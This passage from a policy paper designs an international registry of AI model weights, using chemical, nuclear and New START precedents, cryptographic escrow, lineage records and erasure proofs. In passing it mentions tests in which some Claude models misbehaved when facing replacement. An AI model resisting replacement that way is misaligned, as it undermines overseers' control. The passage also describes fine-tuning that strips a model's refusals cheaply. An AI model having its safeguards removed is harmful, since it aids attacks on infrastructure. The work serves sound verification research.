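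A site abroad can involve three governments. A developer in State A might rent servers in State C from a cloud company based in State B, and each government could leave the declaration to the others. The chemical weapons rules give the main responsibility to the host. OPCW's *A. Declarations* requires a state with another state's chemical weapons on its territory to arrange with that state for the weapons to be declared, or explain why it cannot. If another state has abandoned the weapons, the host must declare them within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for it. OPCW's *Section G Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (2008) calls for a separate form for each location or storage area.

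This rule would work less well for weights, because State C may not know what it is hosting. Officials can open a bunker and find foreign shells, but an encrypted copy of Heron-2 on a rented server looks like any other data. The agreement could therefore require two declarations, one from State A because its developer controls the keys and one from State C because the machines are there. If only one state listed the copy, the discrepancy would be visible. If State C had not joined the agreement, inspectors would have no right to enter, so the parties might forbid storing covered weights in such countries.

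An inspection at a military base could expose secrets unrelated to AI, and Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. However, armed forces that use Heron-2 will probably want a copy on a network with no outside connection. They could keep it in a separate building at the edge of the base, with its own entrance, and State A could declare only that building. A copy on a warship doesn't fit the definition well because its coordinates keep changing, so the registry would have to identify the ship instead.

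### What the chemical weapons precedent lacks

OPCW specifies that a state must give the name and coordinates of each chemical weapons storage facility, with a detailed diagram showing the boundary and the bunkers. The state must list how many items of each type the facility holds and the weight of chemical in each. Because the state also declares its total quantity of each chemical, the site inventories have to add up to the national figure. The same structure would suit model weights. Heron-2's entry lists two persistent copies at Site 1 and one at each of the other sites, which matches the declared total of four. Inspectors could check one site at a time.

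The rules that keep a chemical inventory accurate are harder to apply to AI models. By the time a state submits its declaration, it must have stopped moving chemical weapons out of storage, except to destroy them. It may maintain the weapons but not replace the chemical inside them or modify their original characteristics. A company that runs Heron-2 commercially could not accept either restriction, because it regularly sends copies to new places and changes the model.

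Inspectors can also seal a chemical store to show whether anybody has removed stock. A seal on a cabinet door would not reveal that somebody had sent out a copy of a model by cable, so inspectors would also have to seal the unused network sockets and watch the ones in use.

The greatest difference is that a government that handed over a map of its chemical weapons depots had promised to empty them, while State A would be declaring where it keeps a model it intends to go on using. The Convention gave states ten years from its entry into force to destroy their most dangerous chemical weapons, with extensions to 15 years at most.

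### The case for a few sites

A shorter list of storage sites is easier to check, and the sites on it are easier to guard. RAND treats moving all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a critical part of its second security level, because many other protections depend on it. For example, a company can't control access to a copy it has lost track of.

Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion when they consider verification. If an agreement forbade certain uses of Heron-2, inspectors would need to know about every running copy and confirm that each one had the agreed oversight. Scher and Thiergart consider several ways to ensure that inspectors know about every running copy, such as encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, or placing controls on nearly all the world's AI chips. They think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a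 few monitored places.

In a strict version, the weights would stay in the data centre where the developer trained them, or in a few others. Scher and Thiergart rate this as moderately feasible and one to five years away. The security would have to work even against the state that operates the data centre, which might itself try to remove a copy. They suggest that other countries could help secure the data centre.

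### What centralisation costs

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a user 10,000 kilometres from the model waits an extra tenth of a second for each round trip. Someone reading a typed answer would hardly notice, but a program that made 300 requests one after another would take 30 seconds longer.

Scher and Thiergart mention a speculative compromise in which most of the model runs anywhere and a small part, such as one layer, runs only in a monitored data centre. This could be very slow over long distances. A language model goes through all its layers for every word fragment it generates, so an answer of 500 fragments would need 500 round trips to the data centre. If each round trip took 0.1 seconds, this would add 50 seconds.

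A service with fewer sites is also more vulnerable to failures. The table assumes that each site is out of action for 1 per cent of the year, independently of the others.

| Sites that run Heron-2 | Time per year with every site down | Replicas needed to keep 600 if one site fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | Impossible |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 1,200 |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 900 |
| 10 | Practically none | 670 |

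Going from two sites to three saves 300 replicas, or about 4,800 chips. Going from three to ten saves another 230 replicas but adds seven places to guard and inspect. A faulty software update can stop every site at once, so real failures are not fully independent and extra sites help less than calculated here.

Centralisation also gives the host government more power. If all the sites are in State A, its government can cut off users in other countries. A single attack or power failure also does more damage. Work inside the developer may suffer too, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some thought a company could secure its weights only if it limited access to perhaps a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

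### How quickly a list goes out of date

A-018, the 1-terabyte version of Heron-2, contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so it crosses a connection of 10 gigabits per second in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. If State A updated its site list every 90 days, the interval in MIRI's draft treaty for chips, the file could cross that connection 9,720 times between two reports.

A narrower connection would slow this down. One of RAND's designs for research use lets staff run any program on the server that holds the weights but limits the server's output to 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, copying out a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the data, because a compressed or partial copy may be good enough. Copying out a tenth would still take 28 years.

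This works for a vault or a research cluster, but a site that serves the public has to send out its answers. If each of Heron-2's 600 replicas produced 1,000 word fragments per second, at four bytes each, the answers would come to about 207 gigabytes per day. A connection with just enough capacity for those answers could carry out all 2 terabytes of Heron-2 in under ten days. RAND's experts disagreed about whether output limits could be effective without harming legitimate use. Limits on a network connection also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

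### The list as a target list

A correct site list would help State A's enemies. Spies would learn which buildings' staff to recruit, and saboteurs would learn how many buildings to destroy. If an attacker destroyed all three of Heron-2's sites at once, State A would have to repeat months of training. RAND's examples of physical attacks on computer systems include a raid by masked thieves on a shared data centre in Chicago, reported in 2007.

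For large sites, the list may add little to what rivals already know. Site 2 has about 9,600 chips and needs a lot of power, so a foreign intelligence service has probably found it, though it may not know which models run there. Site 3 could be a cabinet in an ordinary office building, and secrecy may protect it better than guards would. The objection is therefore most serious for backups and other small stores.

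State A could send the list only to an international body. But a spy in that body could obtain every member's list, and State A could not take its own list back if the agreement collapsed.

### Sealing a statement with a commitment

A cryptographic commitment lets State A fix its list now and show it later. To commit to a statement m, State A picks a long random number r, joins the two and publishes the hash:

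C = H(r ‖ m)

To open the commitment, it reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute C.

The random number r keeps the statement m hidden. Suppose m is "Site 3 holds 1 copy of A-017". If the hash didn't include r, a rival who knew the wording could hash the sentence with every number of copies from 0 to 1,000 and see which result matched. With a secret 256-bit r, the rival would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values of r for each version.

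The hash function stops State A from changing its declaration later. To open C as "0 copies", State A would need to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to do.

If State A put its whole list into one commitment, however, it would have to reveal everything or nothing.

### An escrow for North Korea

Philippe and colleagues designed a cryptographic escrow that a state can open one site at a time. Their example was the nuclear talks between the United States and North Korea. Washington wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites, while Pyongyang feared handing over a target list that the United States could use if the talks failed. The escrow has four steps:

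1. Lay a grid over the map. North Korea fits within 7 degrees of longitude and 6 degrees of latitude. With one point for every minute, or sixtieth of a degree, the grid has 420 × 360 = 151,200 points, about 1.4 kilometres apart from east to west and 1.8 from north to south.
2. Write a statement for every point, either describing the site there or recording that there is none. Philippe and colleagues expected 100 to 200 sites, so more than 99.8 per cent of the points would be empty.
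3. Commit to each statement, using one random number from North Korea and another from the inspectors. The inspectors' number proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it.
4. Combine the commitments in a Merkle tree and hand over only the root, which can be as short as 32 bytes.

A point's coordinates determine its place in the tree. Its column and row numbers, each written as nine binary digits, form an 18-digit path from the root. Each digit indicates whether to take the left or right branch, so every point has exactly one leaf. North Korea could not put both "missile store" and "nothing here" in the tree for the same point and choose between them later.

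To disclose a site, North Korea would reveal that site's statement, the random numbers and 18 other hashes. The other sites would remain hidden. Each statement has layers, so North Korea could reveal the type of facility first and its inventory only shortly before an inspection. Inspectors would gain more confidence if they could choose the sites at random, although North Korea would probably prefer to start with sites that were already known.

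The empty points matter when the United States suspects an undeclared site. It would give the coordinates, and North Korea would have to open the leaf for that point. If the leaf described a site, the two sides would plan an inspection for later. If the leaf recorded no site, a special inspection would have to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. North Korea could not add the site after hearing the accusation, so leaving out any site would be a risk.

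### The escrow applied to Heron-2

Suppose that State A covers 8 degrees of latitude and 10 of longitude. At the same spacing, its grid has 480 × 600 = 288,000 points. On 31 March, State A hands over the root of its tree and announces two totals, three sites and four persistent copies of Heron-2. The leaves contain the following:

| Leaf | Outer layer | Inner layer |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Data centre, one cage, in use | A-017: two persistent copies |
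| Site 2 | Commercial cloud, in use | A-017: one persistent copy, up to 600 replicas |
| Site 3 | Backup vault, in use | A-017: one persistent copy |
| Each of the other 287,997 | No site | Empty |

The inner layer also contains the model's hash and has its own random number, because "one persistent copy" would be easy to guess.

State A opens the leaf for Site 2 in April, since everyone already knows about that site, and the leaf for Site 1 in June. It keeps the leaf for the vault sealed until the second year. In September, another state suspects that a ministry holds a copy and gives the building's coordinates. State A has to open the leaf for those coordinates, which contains "No site", and inspectors visit the ministry. If they find a drive containing Heron-2 that was already there in March, State A has made a false declaration that it can no longer change.

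The announced totals help expose false entries. Without them, State A could list a one-copy site at each of thousands of points, and almost any drive inspectors found would be at a declared site. If State A had declared a total of four, the false entries would be exposed as soon as it had to open more than a few of them.

The agreement would also have to limit the number of challenges, because a rival with unlimited challenges could name all 288,000 points and obtain the whole list. With ten challenges a year, its annual chance of guessing the vault's location would be about 1 in 29,000. A rival that already suspected a location would have a better chance, but its challenge would reveal that suspicion.

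### Why a map grid suits warheads better

The escrow stops State A from rewriting its declaration, but a false declaration produces an equally valid root. State A could have put "No site" at the ministry's point from the start, and all the hashes would still match. Other states would need some other reason to suspect the right building before the challenge could help them.

Philippe and colleagues rely on conditions that do not hold for weights. In their scenario, North Korea agrees not to move its weapons between sites, and satellites monitor for movement. Satellites may detect a missile being moved by lorry, but they cannot detect a file being sent over a cable. If State A learned of a challenge at the ministry, it could send the copy elsewhere and wipe the drive before the inspectors arrived.

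State A could also claim that a copy had reached the ministry only yesterday. The root of 31 March would not prove where a file was in September, so if the agreement allows copies to move, State A needs a new root after every move, and each challenge has to specify a date.

The spacing of the grid is also a problem. Each of North Korea's points covers about 2.6 square kilometres. A missile base may be the only important site in an area that size, but in a capital city the same area can contain hundreds of offices, any of which could hold a drive. A grid with a point for every second of latitude and longitude would have 544 million points for North Korea, and each would still cover every floor of a building. Copies that State A kept abroad would be outside its grid, so the host countries would have to include them in theirs.

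A grid works best for sites like Site 2, because thousands of chips cannot be sent over a network and take time to install elsewhere. For the vault, the escrow would provide little more than a sealed statement of where a file was on one day.

### Tracking each warhead instead of each place

Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, proposes a system for objects that move. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of entries that record events such as a journey, a repair or its dismantlement. An entry includes the time, location, operation and people responsible, along with the hash of the previous entry. The owner commits to each field and sends the other state a single root for the entry. The owner cannot later alter an entry without breaking the link to the next one.

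The owner also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the new entry follows the treaty's rules without revealing the information behind it. For example, the proof can show that the location is on an agreed list. In one hypothetical case, the rules allow 72 to 80 hours for a warhead to travel by rail from Trekhgorny to Komsomolsk-on-Amur, and a blizzard delays it by 24 hours. Russia cannot produce the usual proof, so it has to mark the entry as an exception and explain the delay.

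At agreed intervals, each state can pick some of the other's entries and ask to see particular fields, such as the location. Until then, it does not know how many warheads the entries describe.

State A could use such passports for Heron-2. A proof could show that a copy had moved between two declared sites without revealing which ones, so State A would disclose a location only when another state asked for it. Perry also derives all the random numbers from one secret key, so State A would not have to store a separate number for every commitment. If State A lost the key, though, it might be unable to open any of the commitments.

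The prototype took about 37 minutes to prepare and make each proof, which the other state could check in less than 25 milliseconds. In that time, State A could send A-018 over a 10-gigabit connection almost three times. The commitment took only 0.16 seconds, so State A could send it before a transfer and the proof afterwards. Much of the delay comes from using both an American and a Russian hash function. Perry estimates that a function designed for such proofs could make the hashing part of the calculation more than 100 times smaller.

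Faster proofs would not solve the problem of copying. A warhead remains one object throughout its life, so one passport is enough. Each new copy of Heron-2 needs its own passport, but State A could choose not to create one, and the passports of the four declared copies would still pass every check.

The warhead system, which Perry intends to complement on-site inspections, also depends on accurate national records. The United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep their inventories correct, because a misplaced warhead could lead to theft or unauthorised use, and foreign intelligence might expose false records. An AI developer has weaker reasons to track every research copy of a model.

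## Recording new versions, derivatives and transfers

Heron-2's entry shows that State A made a backup copy on 3 March and registered a quantised version on 20 March. Without updates, the baseline declaration would soon be wrong, so an agreement would have to define which events a state must report and how quickly. The schedule below is one possibility, and its five-day periods come from nuclear arms control.

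| Event | What the notice would contain | When it would be due |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Hash, size, training run and sites | Before anyone uses the model, and at most 5 days after training ends |
| New checkpoint kept | Hash, training run and date | In a daily batch |
| Derivative | Parent's hash, type of change and new hash | In a daily batch, or within 5 days for a major change |
| Copy made, moved or deleted | Sites, change in number and new total | Within 5 days |
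| New site | Location, boundary and operator | 14 days before the first copy arrives |
| Transfer to another state | Model, recipient, and whether the sender keeps a copy | Before the transfer, from both states |
| Loss or theft | Model, missing copy, and whether the keys are missing too | 24 hours after discovery |
| Public release | Hashes of the published files, date and place of publication | 30 days before release |

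A checkpoint would count as kept if it still existed 48 hours after the training software saved it. Such software often overwrites older checkpoints sooner, and reporting a file that no longer exists has little point.

A transfer would occur when another state, or a company under its jurisdiction, became able to recover the weights. If State A's developer rents servers in State C but is the only one with the keys, State A has opened a new site. If the developer gives the keys to State C's government, State A has made a transfer, but its total number of copies falls only if it also deletes one.

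### How New START kept its database current

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. The two governments also had to maintain a database of their missiles, launchers and bombers. According to *New START ABA*, the US article-by-article analysis of the treaty, each side had to provide its first data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and then update the whole database every six months. Each side had five days to report most changes between updates. Under that rule, State A would have had until 8 March to report its new backup.

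Some notices were due in advance. A government had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory, so that the other side could watch by satellite. Nobody can watch a file by satellite, but early notice of a model's public release would still be useful, because other governments could use the time to fix software that the model might help people attack.

The notices followed fixed forms, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published. To report a change in the data, a government gave the type of item, its location and identifier, the increase or decrease in number, the new total and the date. Each notice had a serial number and referred to any earlier notice about the same matter. The new total made mistakes easier to find, since if a notice was missing, the next reported change would not account for the difference between the old and new totals. If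 a notice was unclear, the recipient could send a formal request for clarification.

Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, according to the U.S. State Department. An earlier treaty, START, had used identifiers for mobile missiles. The department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines one as a non-repeating production number that the owner applies with its own technology. A missile keeps its number after a repair, but a model's hash changes with every edit, so a registry of weights needs both a permanent number, such as A-017, and the current hash.

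New START exempted warheads from the five-day notices, so the two sides reported warhead numbers only in the six-monthly updates. A weights agreement could likewise require prompt notices for backups and only periodic totals for anything that changes by the hour. New START also covered prototype missiles. A prototype became a "new type" after its twentieth test flight or 30 days before its deployment, unless its owner declared it earlier. Similarly, a registry could open an entry for a training run once its checkpoints passed the agreed threshold. The run would become a registered model when training ended or when somebody first used a checkpoint for real work.

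The treaty counted a missile lost in an accident as eliminated, but the registry should not subtract lost copies. If somebody steals a drive with Heron-2 on it, that copy still exists and State A no longer controls it, so the registry should list it as missing.

### Notices exchanged and notices withheld

The United States and Russia exchanged 1,800 notices in New START's first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance* gives a total of 21,727 by the first data exchange after the treaty's 2021 extension. That is roughly 2,150 a year, or six a day, for both countries combined.

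Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped sending notices on the 28th. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States then withheld its own data update and, from 1 June, its notices. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In *Statement by the Secretary-General*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026) said its expiry left the two countries' strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

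The suspension provides some evidence of how useful a database remains once updates stop. Almost two years later, the U.S. State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of the year, and it could not certify compliance. It added that notices and inspections would have reduced this uncertainty but not removed it.

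A weights registry would go out of date faster, because satellites cannot follow files as they follow missiles.

### The IAEA's two kinds of report

Nuclear accounting combines a running record with a periodic count. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state divides its nuclear plants into material balance areas, each with its own accounts. The state lists receipts, shipments and other changes in an inventory change report, which is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened. If the same deadline applied to model weights, State A could have waited until 30 April to report its 3 March backup.

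From time to time, the operator also measures everything in the area. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the resulting list, which gives the type, quantity, location and form of the material and any changes since the last report. The state sends a material balance report within 30 days of the count. It compares the measured stock with what the books predict:

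opening stock + increases − decreases = expected stock

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 120 and ships 90, it should have 530. If the operator measures 529, inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the missing kilogram.

The same sum works for persistent copies and has no measurement error. Heron-2 had three copies at the beginning of March and gained one, so inspectors should find four. If they find three, somebody has deleted or removed a copy without a notice, and if they find five, somebody has made one without a notice. The sum fails only when somebody makes a copy and takes it outside the declared sites, because the count stays at four.

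Krawec suggests, as an equivalent for AI, a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, including chips and storage devices. She rates it as hard to introduce soon because no international body has the power to demand it. A list of model files would also need a body with that power.

### How many files a developer makes

If State A has ten training runs that each save a checkpoint every hour, it produces 240 files a day, or 87,600 a year, each with its own hash. In about three months, it would produce more files than it could number under New START in two years, and about as many as the notices the United States and Russia exchanged under the treaty in ten. New START's serial numbers went up to only 9,999 per country in each calendar year, so if State A sent one notice per file, it would run out by 11 February.

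Computers can easily hash checkpoints as fast as a training run saves them. A full checkpoint of a model as large as Heron-2 takes up about 12 terabytes. One processor core would need almost seven hours to hash it, so seven cores per run would be enough.

Storage is a tighter limit, because a year's checkpoints would fill about a million terabytes, so the developer would delete most of them. If it kept one checkpoint from each run per day, it would still have 3,650 new files to report each year, which is more than the number of notifications both parties to New START sent in a typical year.

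Popular open models acquire derivatives quickly. Alibaba said in September 2025 that developers had made more than 170,000 derivatives of its Qwen models, an average of about 220 a day since it published the first Qwen model in August 2023. Qwen is a family of several hundred models, so a single model would have far fewer. The total excludes any derivatives made privately.

### Ways to send fewer notices

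The figures below assume that the ten runs continue all year and that each produces three models that the developer puts to use.

| Method | Notices a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Report every checkpoint | 87,600 | Nobody could read them all |
| Report only models put to use | 30 | A state can stockpile unused models |
| Group checkpoints under their training run, with monthly totals | 120 | The totals do not identify each file |
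| Send one Merkle root a day | 365 | The root reveals nothing until the state opens it |
| Report only changes above a threshold | Depends on the threshold | Small changes can matter greatly |

Reporting only models put to use would produce the shortest registry. "Use" would have to include work for the developer's own staff, or a company could run its best model internally without reporting it. Even then, State A could keep a hundred powerful checkpoints in reserve without reporting them, and a thief could steal any of them.

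Grouping by training run has a precedent in arms control. START assigned each launcher a certain number of warheads, so counting launchers gave an upper limit without counting warheads directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Similarly, a run that lasts 90 days and saves every hour can produce at most 2,160 checkpoints. Inspectors who know the dates and the saving interval can calculate this maximum, but they would need the developer's logs to confirm that nobody had saved files more often. McKernon and colleagues would keep entries current for only the most capable models in each family, but a treaty could not go that far because the other models would go uncounted.

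State A could record every checkpoint by sending one Merkle root a day instead of 240 separate notices. Its software would hash each checkpoint when saving it, and State A would then send the day's 32-byte root and the number of files it covered. If inspectors later found a checkpoint in a declared vault, State A could prove with eight hashes that it was in a particular day's batch. State A could not add a forgotten file to an old batch, because that would change the root. Inspectors could also ask to see the records for five files from each day's batch. That would be 1,825 records a year, slightly fewer than the annual number of notices under New START.

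Perry designed the warhead passports for several updates a day, each generated automatically from the inventory databases that the United States and Russia already keep. A developer's storage software could likewise generate an update whenever it saved, copied or deleted a file of weights.

### Whether honest mistakes would hide cheating

Frequent reporting makes it easier to explain away an omission. If State A filed 87,600 records a year and made a mistake in one of every thousand, it would make about 88 mistakes a year. If inspectors then found an undeclared checkpoint, State A could say it was another mistake. Each side sent about a thousand notices a year under New START, so the same error rate would have produced about one mistake a year.

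Because software errors can cause discrepancies, not every discrepancy should count as a violation, but some would be harder to excuse than others. Software errors usually affect many files at once or follow a pattern, such as every file saved during a power failure. A single missing record for the most capable checkpoint would be harder to attribute to a software error. The agreement could also require a state to correct its own errors within a few days of finding them. If a state had reported 87 mistakes unprompted but failed to mention a hidden model, it would then struggle to claim that the omission was the same kind of error.

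### When a change is large enough to report

The EU already has a threshold of change for a different purpose, which is to decide when a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of a provider. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the computing power used for the original, the threshold for models in the most advanced group is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. When the original developer continues to train its own model, the guidelines generally treat the result as the same model.

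Suppose Heron-2 took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need this much compute. The threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose that another company fine-tunes Heron-2 on 50 million tokens of examples so that it stops refusing to help with attacks on power grids. By the same estimate, this takes 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/67,000 of the threshold. The model would behave very differently in the area that other states care about most, but the EU test would not count the company as a new provider. Even less fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, made it follow almost any harmful instruction.

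Quantisation would also go unnoticed, because it needs little or no training. But State A can run twice as many replicas of A-018 as of Heron-2 on the same chips.

Several small changes can also add up to a large one. Llemma, the mathematics model mentioned earlier, came from Llama 2 in two stages. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 500 billion further tokens to make Code Llama, and another group trained the 7-billion-parameter version on about 200 billion more to make Llemma. Together, the two stages used 35 per cent as many tokens as Llama 2's original training. Each stage took less than a third of Llama 2's training computation, but the total was more than a third. Under an agreement, changes would therefore have to be added up from the last version that a state had fully reported.

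A threshold based on behaviour would catch the fine-tune that removed refusals, but somebody would have to test every version, and the tests could miss an ability that nobody thought to look for. It would be safer to use the threshold only to decide how much detail State A must give. Every derivative that State A keeps would go into the daily batch, whatever its size. Those that used a lot of computation, removed safeguards or did much better on agreed tests would also need an individual notice within five days.

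### What a lineage record contains

A lineage record links a derivative to its parent by giving the parent's hash, the type of change and the derivative's hash. The records below add two invented models to Heron-2's family.

| Entry | Parent's hash | Type of change | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-018 | 7c1e…b94d (Heron-2) | Quantised to 1 byte per parameter | 03d9…71ac |
| A-019 | 7c1e…b94d (Heron-2) | Fine-tuned on 50 million tokens | e582…4f06 |
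| A-020 | 7c1e…b94d (Heron-2) and e582…4f06 (A-019) | Merged, 60 per cent Heron-2 and 40 per cent A-019 | 9ab1…c3d7 |

A merged model has more than one parent, so the form needs room for several hashes. If fine-tuning produced only an add-on file, the record should give the hashes of both the add-on and the original model, since the same add-on might also work on another version of Heron-2 with different results.

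The chain lets inspectors trace A-020 back to Heron-2 without seeing any weights. If tests showed that A-019 could do something the agreement forbade, inspectors would also know to test A-020 next.

But State A writes these records, and it could enter a false parent or register a derivative as a new model. Fingerprint tests could expose many such lies if inspectors had access to both models. They would help much less with a model trained from random weights on Heron-2's answers. For that kind of link, the registry would depend mostly on State A's honesty and the developer's training logs.

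### Repeating the change

Inspectors could check a lineage record by repeating the recorded change on the parent and comparing the result with the declared derivative. To make this possible, State A would also have to preserve the software, the settings and, for fine-tuning, the training data and the order in which it was used. The registry could hold hashes of these items while State A kept the items themselves.

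The time and number of chips needed to repeat a change depend on its type. Repeating a quantisation or merge takes little longer than reading and writing the files. Repeating A-019's fine-tuning would take 128 Nvidia H200 chips a little over an hour and a half, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Repeating Heron-2's original training would occupy all 9,600 chips at Site 2 for about six months. For a long run, inspectors could instead pick two consecutive checkpoints at random and repeat only the hour of training between them.

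Repeating a quantisation or merge should give exactly the same hash, but repeating a training run usually gives a slightly different file. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the standard four-byte format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

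Training involves huge numbers of such sums, split across thousands of processors. Their order can change from one run to the next, and often changes with the type or number of chips. The resulting differences begin in the last digits and can grow as training continues. Two faithful runs of the same training procedure may therefore produce models that behave almost identically but have unrelated hashes.

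Inspectors could accept a result that was close enough, setting the threshold by running the same fine-tuning several times and measuring how far apart the results were. This check would expose a falsely declared parent model or completely different training data. However, it might miss a few extra examples that taught the model a secret behaviour, because their effect on the weights could be smaller than the normal variation between runs.

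The alternative is to make training repeatable bit for bit. Developers can set much of their software to add numbers in a fixed order, although this usually slows it down. Inspectors would also need the same type and number of chips, which might be hard to find after ten years. An agreement could reasonably require exact repetition for short fine-tuning runs and accept approximate results for long ones.

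### After a public release

Suppose State A's developer publishes Heron-2 for anyone to download. Within hours, people in many countries could have copies, and some would start to modify them. The developer's download counter would not show how many copies existed, because one person may download the file several times and another may pass it on without using the website. If the developer withdrew the model the next day, the existing copies would remain.

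A release can also be involuntary. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. State A would report such an event first as a theft and then as a release.

The registry should change the entry's status to "published" and stop asking for a number of copies. The entry could still record:

- the date of release and the hashes of the published files;
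- the last confirmed number of copies before the release;
- any related versions that remain private, such as later checkpoints or a version without safeguards;
- the sites where State A runs the model on a large scale.

The hashes would help settle later disputes. If inspectors found 2 terabytes of unexplained weights in a ministry, State A might say that an official had downloaded Heron-2. A matching hash would confirm that the file was the published model, but not where the ministry had obtained it. If the hash did not match, inspectors could use the published weights as the reference for a fingerprint test, so State A would not have to disclose anything secret.

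Published status should apply only to the exact files the developer released. Otherwise State A could publish A-018, the quantised version, and stop counting copies of the full-precision model. It could also fine-tune the published model in secret and claim that the result was already public. A private derivative above the agreed threshold should therefore have its own entry and count of copies, even if anyone can download its parent.

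## Retiring a model and showing that its copies are gone

A state can never close the entry for a published model, but it may want to close a private model's entry by reporting that it has retired the model. Developers use "retire" for several steps, and only deleting every copy ends a state's holding. The table shows these steps for Heron-2, assuming its developer takes them in order.

| Step | What the developer does | Persistent copies left | Replicas left |
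|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from users | Stops offering the model to the public | 4 | Up to 600, for staff or selected customers |
| Removal from serving machines | Unloads the weights from the chips and clears any disk caches | 4 | None |
| Archiving | Keeps one copy in storage and deletes the rest | 1 | None |
| Deletion everywhere | Destroys every copy | None | None |

Companies' retirement notices are mostly about access. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it on its website for all paying users and offered it to programmers on request, according to its notice *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept selling access through its API, according to its notice *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Neither company had to delete any files to make these changes.

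### Promises to keep old weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The company wants to be able to offer old models again and argues that researchers still have much to learn from them. It also mentions tests with fictional scenarios in which some Claude models misbehaved when facing replacement and, most speculatively, the possibility that models have interests of their own.

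Anthropic calls the promise a small and low-cost first step. Keeping a model available to the public is more expensive, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models a company serves. Running one replica of Heron-2 takes 16 chips, while storing an archived copy takes one drive. Developers therefore have a strong reason to stop running old models but little reason to delete them.

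In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's later notices deal with access. Its *Model Release Notes* announced that GPT-4.5 and o3 would leave ChatGPT in June and August 2026, with no change for programmers. If a developer has said nothing about a retired model's weights, a registry should assume that the developer still has them.

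An agreement that required certain models to be deleted could conflict with a promise like Anthropic's to preserve model weights. The parties would have to override the promise by law or accept that the models would be archived instead.

### Making a file unrecoverable

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current guidance on erasing data from the US standards institute NIST, and it replaced a 2014 version. The public draft defined sanitisation as a process that makes access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The level of effort matters in a treaty, because a method that stops the buyer of a second-hand drive from recovering data may not stop an intelligence service. Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarises the guidance's three levels of sanitisation. "Clear" overwrites the storage that a user can reach, "purge" is meant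 to withstand laboratory attacks, and "destroy" makes the medium unusable.

Overwriting is slow on large drives. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of early experiments in erasing AI servers, describes filling a 1-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second. The speed dropped sharply after about 12 gigabytes, and filling the whole drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, overwriting one copy of Heron-2 would take more than three hours. Solid-state drives also have spare memory cells that the computer cannot address, so old data can survive in them.

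Shredding or burning the drive works even if its software is faulty or designed to deceive. The shredded pieces have to be very small, though, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold all of A-018.

The quickest method is cryptographic erasure, in which the owner keeps the weights encrypted and destroys the key. If the 6,264 stored files in the earlier example depended on two keys, State A could make them all useless by destroying 64 bytes. This is possible with the encryption specified in the EU Code, which has at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect secrets. According to NIST (2025), the new guidance adds advice on destroying the keys themselves and on when an owner may rely on keys managed by someone else.

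Cryptographic erasure fails if anybody ever saved the weights unencrypted or copied the key. A careful developer will have copied the key, because losing it would mean losing the model. Inspectors would then have to trace every backup of the key.

Backups and caches make every method slower. To protect against extortion, companies often lock backups so that not even an administrator can delete them before a fixed date. A backup tape may also hold other customers' data, so its owner can't simply shred it. If each model were encrypted with its own key, the developer could destroy that key and make the model unreadable without affecting anything else on the tape. To clear caches, the developer first has to find every machine that holds a copy, including any that were switched off when the deletion order went out.

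### Proving that a device holds nothing else

An inspector who watches a progress bar reach 100 per cent has learned only what State A's software displays. A proof of secure erasure gives better evidence by filling the device with data that the inspector chose. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

1. The inspector cuts the device off from all others.
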